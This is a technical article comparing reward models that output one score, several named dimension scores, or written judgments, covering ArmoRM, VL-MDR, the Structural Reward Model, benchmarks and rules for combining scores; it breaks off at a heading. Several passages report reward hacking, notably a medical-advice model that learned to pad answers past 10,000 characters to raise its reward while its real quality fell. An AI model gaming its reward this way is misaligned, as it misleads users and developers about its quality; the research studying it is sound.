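# Reward models that score named dimensions, compared with scalar and generative reward models

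## What a reward model reports: one number, several named scores, or a written judgment

A reward model is a machine-learning model that evaluates how good a response to a prompt is. Developers of large language models use these evaluations during training to determine which kinds of response become more likely, and after training to pick the best of several candidate responses.

Most reward models return a single number. Some score named aspects of quality, such as relevance or factuality, and others write out an assessment before giving a score or a choice. The designs differ in how much they reveal about what is wrong with a bad answer, how much compute they need, how often they match human judgments, and how reliable they remain when the inputs change or when a language model is trained against them for a long time.

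Researchers were training models on automatic judgments of text before chatbots. As Gehrmann (2025) recounts in *Reward Models Are Metrics in a Trench Coat*, researchers in translation and summarisation used to reward text generators for sharing words with a reference text, and got garbled output that scored well. This was an early case of reward hacking, in which a trained model raises its reward without improving in the intended way. Christiano and colleagues introduced reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) in 2017, for games and robotics, and Stiennon and colleagues applied it to summarisation in 2020. Gehrmann also points out that an evaluation metric usually measures one narrow thing, while a reward model for a general assistant has to cover many kinds of task and judge whether the assistant refuses the right requests.

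In RLHF, the language model writes responses to a batch of prompts and the reward model scores them. An optimiser, usually proximal policy optimisation (PPO), then adjusts the language model's parameters to make high-scoring responses more likely. Best-of-N selection is simpler and changes no parameters. The language model writes N responses, the reward model scores each, and the user sees only the top one. *RewardBench 2* (Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues, 2025) used N = 16 to test how much different reward models help.

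### From preference pairs to a score

The training data for a reward model usually consists of preference pairs: two responses to one prompt, with a label for the preferred one. The labels come from human annotators or, more cheaply, from other language models. To get from such labels to a score, most developers rely on a model of paired comparisons that Bradley and Terry published in 1952. It assigns each response a number r and makes the probability of a preference depend on the gap between two such numbers:

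P(A preferred to B) = σ(r(A) − r(B)), where σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z))

The sigmoid function σ maps any difference in scores to a number between 0 and 1. If r(A) is 1.9 and r(B) is 1.2, the difference is 0.7, and the model's probability that A is preferred is σ(0.7), or about 0.67. Equal scores give a probability of exactly one half.

Training minimises the average, over all pairs, of

loss = −log σ(r(preferred) − r(rejected))

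With the gap of 0.7, the loss is about 0.40 if the annotator chose A and about 1.10 if the annotator chose B. A pair that the model already ranks correctly by a gap of 4 contributes only 0.02, so the parameters change mostly in response to pairs that the model scores closely or ranks incorrectly.

*RewardBench* (Lambert, Pyatkin and colleagues, 2024) describes the common way to build a scalar reward model. Developers take a pretrained language model (the backbone) and replace the final layers, which would predict the next word, with a linear layer (the head) that outputs one number. The model needs a single forward pass, meaning one run of the network over the prompt and response with all tokens processed in parallel.

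A score such as 1.9 means very little until it is compared with the score of another response to the same prompt. The loss depends only on the difference between the scores of the two responses in a pair, so adding 10 to every score doesn't change it. Because both responses answer the same prompt, the model could even add a different constant for each prompt. Liu, Xu and colleagues (2025) note in their survey *Enhancing Large Language Model Reasoning with Reward Models* that this objective leaves absolute scores unconstrained, and *The Hitchhiker's Guide to System 1 Models* (2026) warns against reading the score as a probability that the answer is correct.

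Giving each response a single number also ranks all responses in one order. If people prefer A to B, B to C and C to A, no set of scores can reproduce their choices. *Interpretable Preferences via Multi-Objective Reward Modeling and Mixture-of-Experts* (Wang, Xiong and colleagues, 2024) mentions this limit of the Bradley-Terry model. Cyclic preferences like these can arise when people weigh accuracy in one comparison and readability in the next.

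### One question, two answers, three verdicts

In an invented example for comparing the designs, a user asks which power bank they can take on a flight. The assumed rule allows power banks of up to 100 watt-hours in the cabin without the airline's approval.

Answer A gives that limit correctly in two flat sentences and adds that power banks should not go in checked luggage. Answer B is friendlier and better organised, and it explains how to find the capacity on the label. But it wrongly gives the limit as 300 watt-hours, so a traveller who believes it may lose the power bank at security.

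A scalar reward model might return 1.9 for A and 1.2 for B, the gap worked out above. The ranking is right, but the two numbers don't show the false limit. If the model had instead scored B higher because it reads so much better, the numbers alone wouldn't have revealed the mistake.

This happens with real models. In *RM-Bench*, Liu, Yao and colleagues (2024) gave one reward model three short explanations of Schrödinger's cat. The correct one, which refers to quantum superposition, scored 4.48. A copy made false by changing "superposition" to "entanglement" scored 4.47. A longer version of the false answer scored highest, at 4.66. The paper attributes this to the answer's length, which is plausible, but no one could identify the cause from the three scores alone.

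A structured reward model builds its verdict from separate assessments on dimensions, that is, on named aspects of quality that its developers fixed in advance. With four dimensions, the power-bank answers might come out like this:

| Dimension | Answer A | Answer B |
|---|---|---|
| Relevance | 0.8 | 0.9 |
| Factuality | 0.9 | 0.2 |
| Timeliness | 0.7 | 0.8 |
| Style | 0.5 | 0.9 |

From B's score of 0.2 for factuality, a developer can see that the problem is in the answer's facts, but not which sentence contains the error. The table also doesn't show which answer is better overall. B leads on three of the four dimensions, but A has the higher plain average, 0.725 to 0.70. That is a very small margin when B's error could lead someone to lose their power bank. Somebody has to decide how to combine the scores, and that decision can change which answer wins.

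The 0.2 also has a meaning by itself only if training tied it to a scale. If annotators gave absolute ratings, developers can do this by penalising the squared difference between the predicted and actual rating on each dimension. If the dimension scores are learned from pairwise comparisons instead, only the differences between responses' scores are meaningful, as with Bradley-Terry scores.

A generative reward model produces its judgment as text, usually with a rationale before the verdict. For this pair, the output might be "B puts the limit at 300 watt-hours, but the rule is 100. B's clearer layout does not make up for this, so A is better." This is the most specific of the three outputs because it identifies the faulty claim and gives the correct figure. The text alone cannot show whether the written reason produced the choice.

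### What the verdict contains and how the model computes it

The content of a reward model's verdict and the way the model computes it are separate questions. The content may be a number, a vector of scores, or text. The model may compute it in one forward pass or through sequential decoding, which generates text one token at a time, with each step starting only after the previous one finishes. Papers often more or less treat each type of output as a different kind of model, which causes some confusion. In textbook cases, a number comes from a forward pass and a rationale from decoding, but many actual systems don't follow this pattern.

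Two surveys of reward models have no separate category for models that score several named dimensions in one pass. *Sailing by the Stars* (Wu, 2025) rightly treats a reward model's architecture and the format of its reward as different design choices, but it still defines the architectures by their output: scalar models assign a score, generative models write a critique, and "semi-scalar" models do both. The survey by Liu, Xu and colleagues has two main families: discriminative models, which return only a score, and generative models.

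So models that score named dimensions can end up classed with models that produce only one score. ArmoRM (Wang and colleagues) scores 19 named objectives in one forward pass, then weights them into one number. *Fast-Slow Thinking RM* (Wu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) lists it among the scalar reward models, and *Structural Reward Model* (Liu, Liang and colleagues, 2025) lists it among the "regression-based" ones. Both labels are defensible because the final output is a number, but a reader could not tell from those comparisons that it combines 19 scores.

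VL-MDR, a reward model for responses about images, is an even stranger case. *Learning What Matters* (Chen, Huang and colleagues, 2026) describes discriminative reward models as opaque "black boxes" and presents VL-MDR, with its 21 named dimensions, as the remedy, but its results list VL-MDR under "Discriminative RMs". That label fits how VL-MDR computes its scores, but it obscures the fact that a developer can see how a response scored on named dimensions.

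A reward model can also generate text and still report only one number. In the Structural Reward Model, five side models write notes on a response, and a scalar reward model takes the prompt, response and notes and returns a single score. The paper illustrates this with two accounts of the Apollo 11 landing, which score 0.87 and 0.43. Someone who wants to know why the second account scored lower has to go back to the notes, and the score doesn't show how much each note counted.

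Wu and colleagues supply the remaining combination, a language model that judges without writing a rationale. Their prompt contains the question and both responses, and the model answers with its first token, either "A" or "B", which takes one forward pass. The same model goes on to reason in text only when its confidence in that token is low.

ArmoRM, VL-MDR and the Structural Reward Model are all structured reward models in the sense used above, because each uses separate assessments on fixed dimensions to reach its verdict. "Structural Reward Model" is the name of one particular system and is abbreviated SRM, but Wu and colleagues use the same abbreviation for scalar reward models.

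Whatever their output, reward models also differ in whether they score each response alone (pointwise) or compare two responses and pick one (pairwise). The difference hardly matters for a single preference pair, but it does for best-of-N. With 16 candidates, a pointwise model scores each one and the highest score wins, while a pairwise judge that returns only a choice needs something like a knockout tournament, with 15 comparisons.

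### How researchers test reward models

The standard measure is pairwise accuracy, the share of preference pairs in which the reward model ranks the preferred response higher. Guessing gives 50%. The highest achievable accuracy is often well below 100% because people disagree. Lambert and colleagues put it at 60 to 70% for some older preference datasets. This is one reason newer benchmarks tend to use pairs with a checkable difference, such as working code and code with a bug.

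The measure is awkward to apply to a model that returns a vector of scores. Liu and colleagues specify for RM-Bench that such vectors should be compared element by element. In the power bank example, A wins on one dimension and B on three, which doesn't yet rank one above the other. In practice, most structured models first combine their scores into a single number, so the benchmark tests the combined score but not the individual dimensions.

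Benchmark accuracy seems to predict how useful a reward model is for best-of-N. Malik and colleagues ran 113 reward models and found a correlation of 0.87 between their benchmark scores and the quality of the answers they selected. The link was much looser for reinforcement learning. In PPO runs with 17 reward models, those with low benchmark scores led to poor results, but those with scores from decent to good led to about the same outcome, and some high scorers did badly because their backbone came from a different model lineage than the language model being trained.

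Five benchmarks recur in the literature on these designs.

**RewardBench** (2024) has just under 3,000 pairs of responses, one preferred and one rejected, in four main sections: ordinary chat, hard chat with trick questions, safety, and reasoning, which includes code. A fifth section of older preference test sets counts at half weight. The score is pairwise accuracy.

**RewardBench 2** (2025), from much the same group, is considerably harder. For most of its 1,865 prompts, the reward model must pick the one correct response out of four, so guessing yields 25%. The six domains are factuality, precise instruction following, maths, safety, focus (staying on topic) and ties, where several answers are equally right and the reward model should not strongly favour any one of them.

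**RM-Bench** (2024) tests whether a reward model detects small errors without being influenced by presentation. Every prompt has a correct and an incorrect answer, each written in three styles (concise, detailed, and detailed with formatting), which makes nine comparisons. In the easy setting the correct answer has the more elaborate style, in the normal setting the styles match, and in the hard setting the incorrect answer has the more elaborate style. The power-bank pair resembles the hard setting because its incorrect answer is more polished than its correct one.

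**JudgeBench** (2024) covers knowledge, reasoning, maths and coding. *AdaJudge* (2026) describes it as a test of objective correctness rather than subjective preference. JudgeBench scores are not always comparable, because some researchers run only part of the benchmark. ArmoRM scores 59.7% in the comparison by Wu and colleagues and 51.9% in the Structural Reward Model paper, which focused on the knowledge questions.

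**VL-RewardBench** applies the same kind of test to models that take images as well as text. Its three categories are general questions, hallucination (describing things that are not in the picture) and reasoning. Researchers report overall accuracy and macro accuracy, the plain average of the three categories. The two can differ by several points when a model is much better at one category than the others. For example, Chen and colleagues report 73.0% overall accuracy and 68.8% macro accuracy for Skywork-VL-Reward, a scalar model.

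## Scoring named dimensions in one pass and combining the scores

A scalar reward model has one head on its backbone, but a backbone can carry several. After the forward pass, the model holds a vector f of a few thousand numbers at the last token of the response. That token attends to everything before it, so f can carry information about the whole prompt and response. The simplest head for a dimension k is a list of weights w_k, one for each entry in f:

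r_k = w_k · f

A model that scores nineteen dimensions needs nineteen such lists, but its backbone still runs only once. A simple model of this kind from NVIDIA rates every assistant turn in a conversation from 0 to 4 for helpfulness, correctness, coherence, complexity and verbosity. *Bradley-Terry and Multi-Objective Reward Modeling Are Complementary* (2025) puts a head for overall preference on the same backbone as the attribute heads and trains them together.

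*IntelliAsk* (2026) uses larger heads. It scores research questions for effort, evidence and grounding, and gives each dimension a small transformer that reads the last 50 output tokens. This worked better than an ordinary feed-forward head. Each head picks a grade, and the total is the unweighted sum of the grades.

A reward model that scores several dimensions must have a rule for combining the scores, because PPO and best-of-N both need a single number per response. Designs differ mainly in where the labels for each dimension come from and how the model combines the scores.

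### ArmoRM: rated attributes and a gate

ArmoRM (2024) is the origin of the gated design, in which the weights on the dimensions change with the prompt. Wang and colleagues began from a complaint about preference pairs. Annotators of some datasets rate each response on a scale, and developers then convert the ratings into pairs. Two responses rated 1 and 5 end up with the same label as two rated 2 and 3. ArmoRM's heads learn from the ratings themselves, by minimising the squared error

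Σ_k (r_k − rating_k)²

The ratings come from eight datasets with different scales, which the developers mapped onto a range from 0 to 1. No single dataset covers all 19 objectives. A response from the HelpSteer dataset, for example, has ratings for five objectives, and the loss leaves out the other 14.

The backbone is a Llama-3 8B model that another group had already trained as a scalar reward model. It stays frozen, so fitting the heads is ordinary linear regression on saved vectors, which takes so little compute that it runs on a CPU. Freezing the backbone also limits what the heads can learn. If the earlier training discarded the information that separates honesty from helpfulness, no linear head could recover it.

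Most of the 19 scores turned out to rise with verbosity. The weights in the next step cannot be negative, so any combination of the scores would have favoured long answers. Wang and colleagues therefore subtract a share of the verbosity score from each objective:

r_i′ = r_i − λ_i · r_verbosity

Each λ_i is chosen so that the corrected score has zero rank correlation with verbosity on UltraFeedback, one of the eight datasets. On other data some correlation may remain. The correction also applies the same penalty whether an answer is longer because of padding or because it is more complete.

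The gate is a small network with three hidden layers. Its input is the backbone's vector at the last token of the prompt, which the forward pass computes anyway. A softmax at the end produces 19 weights g_i that are positive and sum to 1, and the reward is

R = Σ_i g_i · r_i′

To train the gate, the developers froze the heads as well and used the Bradley-Terry loss on ten preference datasets. Before computing the loss, they multiplied R by a learned factor that starts at 100. The scores are so close together that this factor makes a large difference. A gap of 0.02 between two responses would give a preference probability of 0.505 without it, even if one response were clearly better, but gives 0.88 with a factor of 100.

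In the published version of the paper, Wang and colleagues replaced the gate with one learned set of weights for all prompts, and the RewardBench score fell from 89.0 to 84.9. Nearly all of the gate's advantage was in hard chat (76.8, up from 62.3 with fixed weights) and reasoning (97.3, up from 92.5), while ordinary chat got slightly worse. The scalar model that supplied the backbone scores 83.6, so 19 rated objectives with fixed weights gained only 1.3 points over it, compared with the 4.1 points added by the gate. The comparison with the scalar model doesn't isolate the effect of the design, because the training data also changed.

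A developer can read the gate's weights for any prompt, but they aren't always easy to interpret. On the page for the released model, *Absolute-Rating Multi-Objective Reward Model*, Wang and colleagues list the three largest weights for a request for synonyms of "beautiful". After the verbosity correction, they are 0.199 for code complexity, −0.109 for verbosity and 0.079 for instruction following. Code complexity gets the largest weight even though the request has nothing to do with code. This can happen because the gate learned only from which response won, so any mix of objectives that ranks the training pairs correctly has an equally low loss, whatever the objectives are called.

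### VL-MDR: three dimensions out of 21

VL-MDR, published in April 2026, applies the idea to questions about images and trains the gate on explicit labels for which dimensions matter. Its 21 dimensions, three for each of seven core capabilities, include object counting, geometry and privacy. Chen and colleagues built it on Qwen2.5-VL-7B. Unlike ArmoRM, it trains the language part of the backbone along with the heads.

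In one forward pass, the model takes the vector h_q at the last token of the question and the vector h_r at the last token of the response. Three heads use these vectors.

The relevance head φ reads h_q and returns a number l_k for each dimension, and σ(l_k) is the predicted probability that dimension k matters for this question. The model sets a mask m_k to 1 for the three most probable dimensions and to 0 for the other 18. The scoring head ψ reads h_r and returns a quality score s_k for all 21. The weighting head ω reads h_q again and returns importance values u_k, which a masked softmax converts into weights:

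α_k = m_k · exp(u_k) / Σ_j m_j · exp(u_j)

The reward is the weighted sum

R = Σ_k α_k · σ(s_k)

Suppose a user uploads a photo of several power banks and asks how many of those on the left are black. The relevance head might select object location, object counting and single-object attributes. With importance values of 1.0, 0.5 and 0, their weights are 0.51, 0.31 and 0.19. A response that scores 0.9 for location, 0.3 for counting and 0.8 for attributes gets a reward of about 0.70, and its low counting score may reflect a miscount.

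The weights depend only on the question, so the model scores both responses in a pair by the same standard. The drawback is that a fault the question gave no reason to expect may not affect the reward. For example, if one answer to the power-bank question also reads out the home address on a luggage tag in the photo, the privacy score has no effect on the reward, because privacy is not among the three selected dimensions. ArmoRM's weights don't depend on the response either, but its softmax keeps every weight above zero.

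Training minimises the sum of three losses, all with equal weight. The first is a cross-entropy loss on the 21 relevance predictions. The other two use the same function of a score difference δ = A − B and a label y, which is 1 if A is better, −1 if B is better and 0 for a tie:

ℓ(δ, y) = max(0, 0.3 − y·δ) if one response is better, and δ² if they tie

The second loss applies this function to the difference in s_k on each labelled dimension and averages the results. The third applies it to the difference in R. If A should win and leads by 0.1, the loss is 0.2. Once A leads by 0.3, the loss is zero and the pair no longer affects the parameters, whereas the Bradley-Terry loss would keep pushing the two scores apart. None of the three losses uses absolute ratings, so a counting score of 0.3 has no fixed meaning, unlike a score from ArmoRM's heads.

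### How three judges labelled the pairs

Chen and colleagues collected about 414,200 preference pairs from seven existing datasets. The original preferences in three of the datasets came from AI models, while those in the other four mainly came from people or were checked by people. None of the datasets had labels for the 21 dimensions, so three large vision-language models (Qwen3-VL-235B, GLM-4.5V and InternVL3-78B) added them.

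Before seeing any response, each judge read the image and the question and named the three dimensions most essential for answering. The developers kept these labels only where the judges agreed. On each agreed dimension, each judge then scored both responses from 0 to 10, named a winner and gave a short reason. Finally, it gave an overall verdict. The judges had instructions to avoid ties and to base the overall verdict mainly on the three dimensions.

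A pair stayed in the dataset only if all three judges reached the same overall verdict and that verdict matched the original label. About 321,300 pairs, or 77.6%, remained. The filter makes the overall labels more reliable, but it doesn't check whether the judges agreed on the winner for each dimension. The scoring head learns from the per-dimension labels, so any bias the judges share is passed on to the scores. Chen and colleagues acknowledge this risk and suggest more human verification.

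The labels are also very uneven. Object location has about 160,000 of the roughly 964,000 dimension tags (16.7%), while code reasoning has perhaps a thousand (0.1%). The judges declared a tie in 44.7% of celebrity recognition cases, despite the instruction. A head trained on so many ties mostly learns to give both responses the same score.

### What the ablation isolates

To find out which parts of the design matter, Chen and colleagues trained five versions on the same random subset of 200,000 pairs and tested them on VL-RewardBench.

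| Version | Winner labels per dimension | Gate | Overall accuracy | Macro accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One score | no | no | 64.55 | 60.87 |
| 21 heads without dimension labels | no | yes | 68.72 | 65.94 |
| Seven labelled dimensions | yes | yes | 67.12 | 64.20 |
| 21 labelled dimensions without gating | yes | no | 69.77 | 68.51 |
| Full model | yes | yes | 70.81 | 69.96 |

The second and last rows give the cleanest comparison. Both versions have 21 heads and a gate, and differ only in whether the scoring head was trained on labels showing which response is better on each dimension. Training on those labels raises overall accuracy by 2.09 points. Removing the gate lowers accuracy by 1.04 points, and replacing the 21 dimensions with seven broad ones lowers it by 3.69.

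The largest gain, 4.17 points, comes from replacing one score with 21 gated heads that have no winner labels. This is two thirds of the total improvement, and it came before the scoring head had learned anything about which output wins on counting or location. It is hard to say what produced the gain, because the second version has more heads and more parameters than the first, as well as a gate. Testing a version with 21 heads, no winner labels and no gate would have helped separate these effects, as would testing one trained on shuffled dimension labels. If shuffled labels worked nearly as well, the names of the dimensions would matter little for accuracy.

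The paper reports one figure per version and doesn't report how much results vary across training runs, so the one-point gain from gating could be partly due to chance. Testing the combined score also can't show whether a low counting score means a counting error.

Chen and colleagues also varied the number of active dimensions and found that accuracy was highest with three. They conclude that further dimensions add noise. The labelling could also explain the result, because the judges had labelled exactly three dimensions per question. For a question about counting, the heads for geometry and privacy got no direct training signal, so their scores would be noisy even if those dimensions were relevant.

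*Pragma-VL* (2026) compared a single-head reward model with two multi-head models that score helpfulness and harmlessness, one in parallel and one in sequence. All three used the same Qwen2.5-VL-7B backbone, and each was used to train a language model. Training against the single-head model made the language model much worse than it was before training, the sequential design brought marginal gains, and the parallel design did best. This is limited evidence for using several heads, because the paper attributes the drop to the single-head model's failure to learn a meaningful reward, and a working scalar reward model would have been a fairer baseline.

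### When style makes up for a false fact

In the power-bank example, the scores for relevance, factuality, timeliness and style were 0.8, 0.9, 0.7 and 0.5 for the correct answer A, and 0.9, 0.2, 0.8 and 0.9 for the false answer B. With weights of 0.4, 0.2, 0.1 and 0.3 in the same order, the totals are

A: 0.32 + 0.18 + 0.07 + 0.15 = 0.72

B: 0.36 + 0.04 + 0.08 + 0.27 = 0.75

The false answer gets the higher combined score. Its low factuality score puts it 0.14 behind A, but its better style adds back 0.12, and small leads in relevance and timeliness add another 0.05. With weights of 0.3, 0.4, 0.1 and 0.2 instead, A wins by 0.77 to 0.61.

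The second set of weights penalizes a false fact more heavily, but a false answer can still win. A false answer that scores 0.2 for factuality and 1.0 for everything else gets 0.68, while a true but clumsy answer that scores 0.9 for factuality and 0.5 for everything else gets 0.66. For a factuality gap of 0.7 to always decide the outcome, factuality would need more than 0.59 of the total weight. The other three dimensions would then count for very little in the many cases where both answers are true.

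Gating helps if it moves the weights from the first set towards the second for questions about rules. But a gate trained on preference pairs learns the labellers' preferences, including any preference for polished prose.

In Chen and colleagues' full pool, the judges' labels on all three dimensions agreed with the overall label in 64.3% of pairs, so any positive weights on those dimensions would produce the same winner. Weights can change the result only in the remaining 35.7%, which includes pairs with answers like B that are good in most respects but wrong in one that matters.

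The stated weights can also misrepresent how much each criterion counts. Fan, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *How Reward Gain Imbalance Shapes Ranking*, studied rewards that average a language-model judge's scores on a list of criteria. For each criterion, they measured the gap Δ_k between the average score of responses that meet it and that of responses that don't. A criterion with stated weight w_k has an effective weight of w_k · Δ_k. Suppose true answers average 0.6 for factuality and false ones 0.4, while well-written answers average 0.9 for style and badly written ones 0.1. If the stated weights are 0.4 for factuality and 0.2 for style, the effective weights are 0.08 and 0.16, so style counts twice as much as factuality despite having half the stated weight.

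Fan and colleagues tried to correct for unequal gaps by rescaling the scores with ground-truth labels, which a developer would rarely have, but the ranking got worse. With Mistral-7B as the judge, the share of response groups in a perfectly correct order fell from 75.3% to 70.3% on one dataset and from 14.9% to 12.4% on another. Part of the reason is that a score with a small gap is often unreliable, and dividing it by a gap of 0.2 multiplies its noise by five.

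*Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* (2026) tested what this kind of compensation does in training. The reward was a weighted sum, as with heads on a backbone, but the scores came from a language-model judge that marked each criterion as met or not met. Training Qwen3-4B to give medical advice with this reward raised its score on criteria of the kind it had trained on from 26.6 to 32.1. Its score on separate criteria, written by physicians and kept out of training, fell from 54.1 to 26.0. Its answers also became four times as long. For "My baby has a fever" the trained model wrote more than 10,000 characters and failed both of the physicians' criteria, one of which was that the advice to see a doctor should not be buried in text.

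The paper found that the reward contained this incentive before any training. Naming one more relevant item in an answer, without discussing it, raised the reward by 7.3 points, while deleting the most important recommendation lowered it by only 0.9 points.

Further experiments kept the wording of the criteria and changed only how the reward combined them. When a group of criteria counted only if every criterion in it held, the score on the physicians' criteria recovered to 34.9. When the judge read the whole list and gave one overall score, it was 36.7. Changing the weights did not help (25.3), and halving the permitted length hardly did (27.1). This is fairly strong evidence that summing the criteria caused much of the harm, though every version stayed far below the untrained model's 54.1. On comparable held-out tests in other subjects, training on the weighted sum lowered the score less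 in science and dialogue than in medicine, and raised it by 16 points in writing.

### Other ways to combine the scores

Several other rules rank the two power-bank answers correctly, and each has its own weakness.

| Rule | Answer A | Answer B | Winner |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weighted sum, first weights | 0.72 | 0.75 | B |
| Weighted sum, second weights | 0.77 | 0.61 | A |
| Factuality must reach 0.5 | passes | fails | A |
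| Minimum of the four scores | 0.5 | 0.2 | A |
| Product of the four scores | 0.25 | 0.13 | A |

A threshold is the most direct way to deal with a false claim, because good style can't make up for a failed check. But someone has to choose the cut-off, and the size of the difference between scores is lost. With a cut-off of 0.5, a score of 0.49 fails, while 0.51 and 0.95 both pass and count the same. Reducing every score to pass or fail also creates many ties. In the study by Fan and colleagues, this lowered the share of perfectly ordered groups on the first dataset from 75.3% to 31.4%.

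In *OG-Rank* (2025), a judge scores an output from −3 to 3 under each of five headings, including safety and format. If the output fails a designated check, such as one for a catastrophic safety problem, a veto sets the score for that heading to −3. But the final reward is a weighted sum of all five scores, so high scores elsewhere can offset the veto unless safety has a very large weight.

Taking the minimum prevents a high score on one dimension from making up for a low score on another, but it also discards most of the information in the vector. Answer A gets a reward of 0.5 because of its flat style, the same as an answer that scores 0.5 on all four dimensions. Raising A's factuality from 0.9 to 1.0 would not change its reward. The rule makes sense only if a 0.5 for style is as bad as a 0.5 for factuality. It also lets a single noisy or irrelevant dimension decide the result.

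All-or-nothing rules have a related problem in reinforcement learning, where the language model learns from differences in reward between its own responses to a prompt. When *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* merged all criteria into one group and required a response to meet every one, all the responses got the same reward in about two thirds of the batches, so the model learned nothing from those batches. Partial credit within each group worked about as well as strict pass or fail, and the paper does not claim that strict pass or fail is better.

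Wang, Nagpal and colleagues (2024), in *Transforming and Combining Rewards for Aligning Large Language Models*, derive a softer rule from probability. They call a response good on property i if it would beat a reference response to the same prompt. Under the Bradley-Terry model, the probability of this is σ(r_i − r_i^ref). If the judgments on different properties are independent, the probability that the response is good on all of them is the product. Taking the logarithm turns the product into a sum:

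u = Σ_i log σ(r_i − r_i^ref)

Their example compares two responses on two properties. One response has a 0.9 probability of beating the reference on each property, while the other has 0.45 on the first and 0.99 on the second. Their raw Bradley-Terry scores add up to the same total, because the other response's excellent second score makes up for its poor first one. The transformed reward prefers the balanced response, whose probabilities multiply to 0.81, against 0.45 for the other. If the power-bank answers' scores are read as probabilities of this kind, the rule gives the product in the last row of the table.

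The effect comes from the shape of log σ. Far above the reference, the curve is almost flat, so raising a dimension's score further adds little to the combined score. Far below, it falls in a straight line, so the combined score keeps dropping as the dimension's score gets worse. VL-MDR also passes each score through a sigmoid but doesn't take the logarithm, so its curve is flat at both ends. Once a dimension's score is very low, lowering it further barely changes the combined score, which leaves room for other dimensions to compensate.

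Wang, Nagpal and colleagues trained a small PaLM 2 model to be both helpful and harmless. They compared their rule for combining transformed rewards with a weighted sum of raw rewards, using the best of nine weight settings for the sum. Their rule did better in both best-of-N selection and reinforcement learning, and its advantage grew as training moved the model further from its starting point. A response counted as a success only if it beat the starting model's median on both helpfulness and harmlessness. This test suits their rule because it is very close to what the rule maximises, but it is also a reasonable description of what a developer wants.

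The method's main practical weakness is that it needs a separate reference score for each prompt, because Bradley-Terry scores are not comparable across prompts. Using one fixed reference score gave worse results than leaving the scores untransformed. For harmlessness, the researchers used the score of a stock refusal as the reference. For helpfulness, they sampled 64 responses to each training prompt and trained two further models to predict the mean and spread of those responses' scores. The independence assumption is also doubtful for many lists of dimensions. For example, the false limit in answer B makes the answer less factual and arguably less relevant, so multiplying the two scores would count one mistake twice.

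Fan and colleagues propose another compromise. They clip each score to a range between a typical low and a typical high value, which they estimate from the group of responses being compared. This stops one extreme score from dominating and avoids the ties that a pass-or-fail rule produces. Clipping was the most accurate method they tested, but it makes the reward for a response depend on which other responses are in the group.

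### The price of dimension labels and of the list

A preference pair needs only one label, but VL-MDR's training data needs three relevant dimensions per question, a winner on each of them and an overall winner. To get these, Chen and colleagues ran two prompts through three large models for a pool of 414,200 pairs, making as many as 2.5 million judgments, and then discarded over a fifth of the pairs. The finished model takes little extra computation to run, since its heads add only 0.25% to the size of the backbone.

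ArmoRM reused existing ratings instead of collecting new ones. Its sources included HelpSteer, rated by 200 annotators in the United States, and UltraFeedback, rated by GPT-4. Both datasets rate helpfulness, and HelpSteer's correctness rating is close to UltraFeedback's truthfulness rating, but Wang and colleagues kept them as separate objectives because the raters had followed different instructions. The gate can therefore split its weight between two versions of helpfulness, which makes the weights harder to interpret.

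The list of dimensions also reflects what was available to reuse. Five of ArmoRM's 19 objectives concern code and one concerns safety. At least two, UltraFeedback's overall score and Argilla's overall quality, are overall ratings rather than separate aspects of quality.

Chen and colleagues drew up their own list of 21 dimensions for VL-MDR. Most name a skill that the question requires, such as locating an object or reading a diagram, rather than a fault in the answer. The paper's abstract gives hallucination as an example of a dimension, but none of the 21 has that name, so an invented object has to be scored under location, attributes or a similar dimension. Chen and colleagues concede that the list may be incomplete for particular fields.

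Adding a missing dimension is much easier in ArmoRM than in VL-MDR. For ArmoRM, a developer needs rated examples, one more regression on the frozen backbone and a new gate. For VL-MDR, the developer would need new labels from the judges, because the added dimension could displace one of the three already selected for a question, and would then have to train the backbone and all three heads again.

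## The Structural Reward Model and its five side models

ArmoRM and VL-MDR turn each dimension into a number and combine the numbers with weights. The Structural Reward Model keeps the assessment of each dimension as text. Its five side models generate notes, which a scalar reward model takes as input. The weighing happens inside the network, so developers don't have to choose a rule for combining the dimensions, but they can't inspect one either.

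Liu and colleagues presented the design in November 2025 in the industry track of EMNLP, a conference on natural language processing. (The RM-Bench paper also has a first author named Liu, but it comes from a different group.)

### The argument from search and recommendation

Liu and colleagues argue that a reward model for industry should assess fixed dimensions with separate, specialised models. A scalar reward model has only the prompt and response as input, so it can check a claim only against what its backbone learned in pretraining. A generative reward model can reason about the response first, but it decodes the reasoning one token at a time, and its developers don't control which aspects the reasoning covers. Search and recommendation products usually work in a single domain where the company already knows which qualities matter, such as relevance, timeliness and authority. When a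 product returns a bad result, engineers need to know which quality failed so they can fix the right component.

The premise about locating faults is the most convincing, but it supports structured reward models in general, including ArmoRM. The premise about missing context is true, but extra information doesn't always improve a judgment. In *Agentic Reward Modeling*, Peng, Qi and colleagues (2025) built RewardAgent, which adds a factuality check and an instruction-following check to ArmoRM's score. When the factuality check used Google results instead of GPT-4o mini's stored knowledge, accuracy on JudgeBench's knowledge questions fell from 68.2% to 60.7%. They suspect that the search results contained noise. With Llama-3-8B, which has less stored knowledge, the same change raised accuracy from 52.9% to 55.2%.

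The complaint about slow decoding is harder to accept, because the side models are also language models that write their notes token by token. They can run in parallel, and the paper reports times close to those of a scalar model, but each side model still has to decode its own note. The complaint about control is more convincing, because the developer of a Structural Reward Model chooses the topic of each note, though not its content.

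### Five kinds of bad case

Liu and colleagues chose the side models by studying errors found through N-fold cross-validation. They split the training data into N parts, trained on all but one and examined the mistakes on the part left out. They then sorted the mistakes by cause and designed one side model for each cause.

| Side model | Problem it addresses | Example | Share of bad cases |
|---|---|---|---|
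| Semantics | Mismatch in meaning | "Portable charger" against "power bank" | 38.7% |
| Entities | Missing background knowledge | Properties of graphene fabric | 22.1% |
| Fact-checking | Factual inconsistency | Overstated battery life | 15.4% |
| Quality | Redundant content | Similar recommendations repeated | 13.2% |
| Style | Wrong tone | Technical specifications in casual language | 9.8% |

These shares are a reasonable basis for choosing what to build. They measure how often each problem occurred in the data, not whether the finished notes identify the right problem.

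The list also doesn't fully fit the paper's argument. The introduction names timeliness and authority as qualities that search engineers care about, but neither has a side model. In the paper's worked example, the semantic note flags an outdated study, so an engineer who wanted to count timeliness failures would have to look for them in the semantic notes.

Another problem is that the appendix does not name the datasets used in the "extensive investigation on public training and evaluation datasets" behind the design. If they included the benchmarks the paper later reports results on, the side models target weaknesses their developers had already seen on those benchmarks, and the results would be somewhat too favourable.

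Liu and colleagues acknowledge that designing the side models takes considerable domain knowledge and tuning. A shop, a medical service and a legal search engine would probably each need a different set.

### How the notes are written and scored

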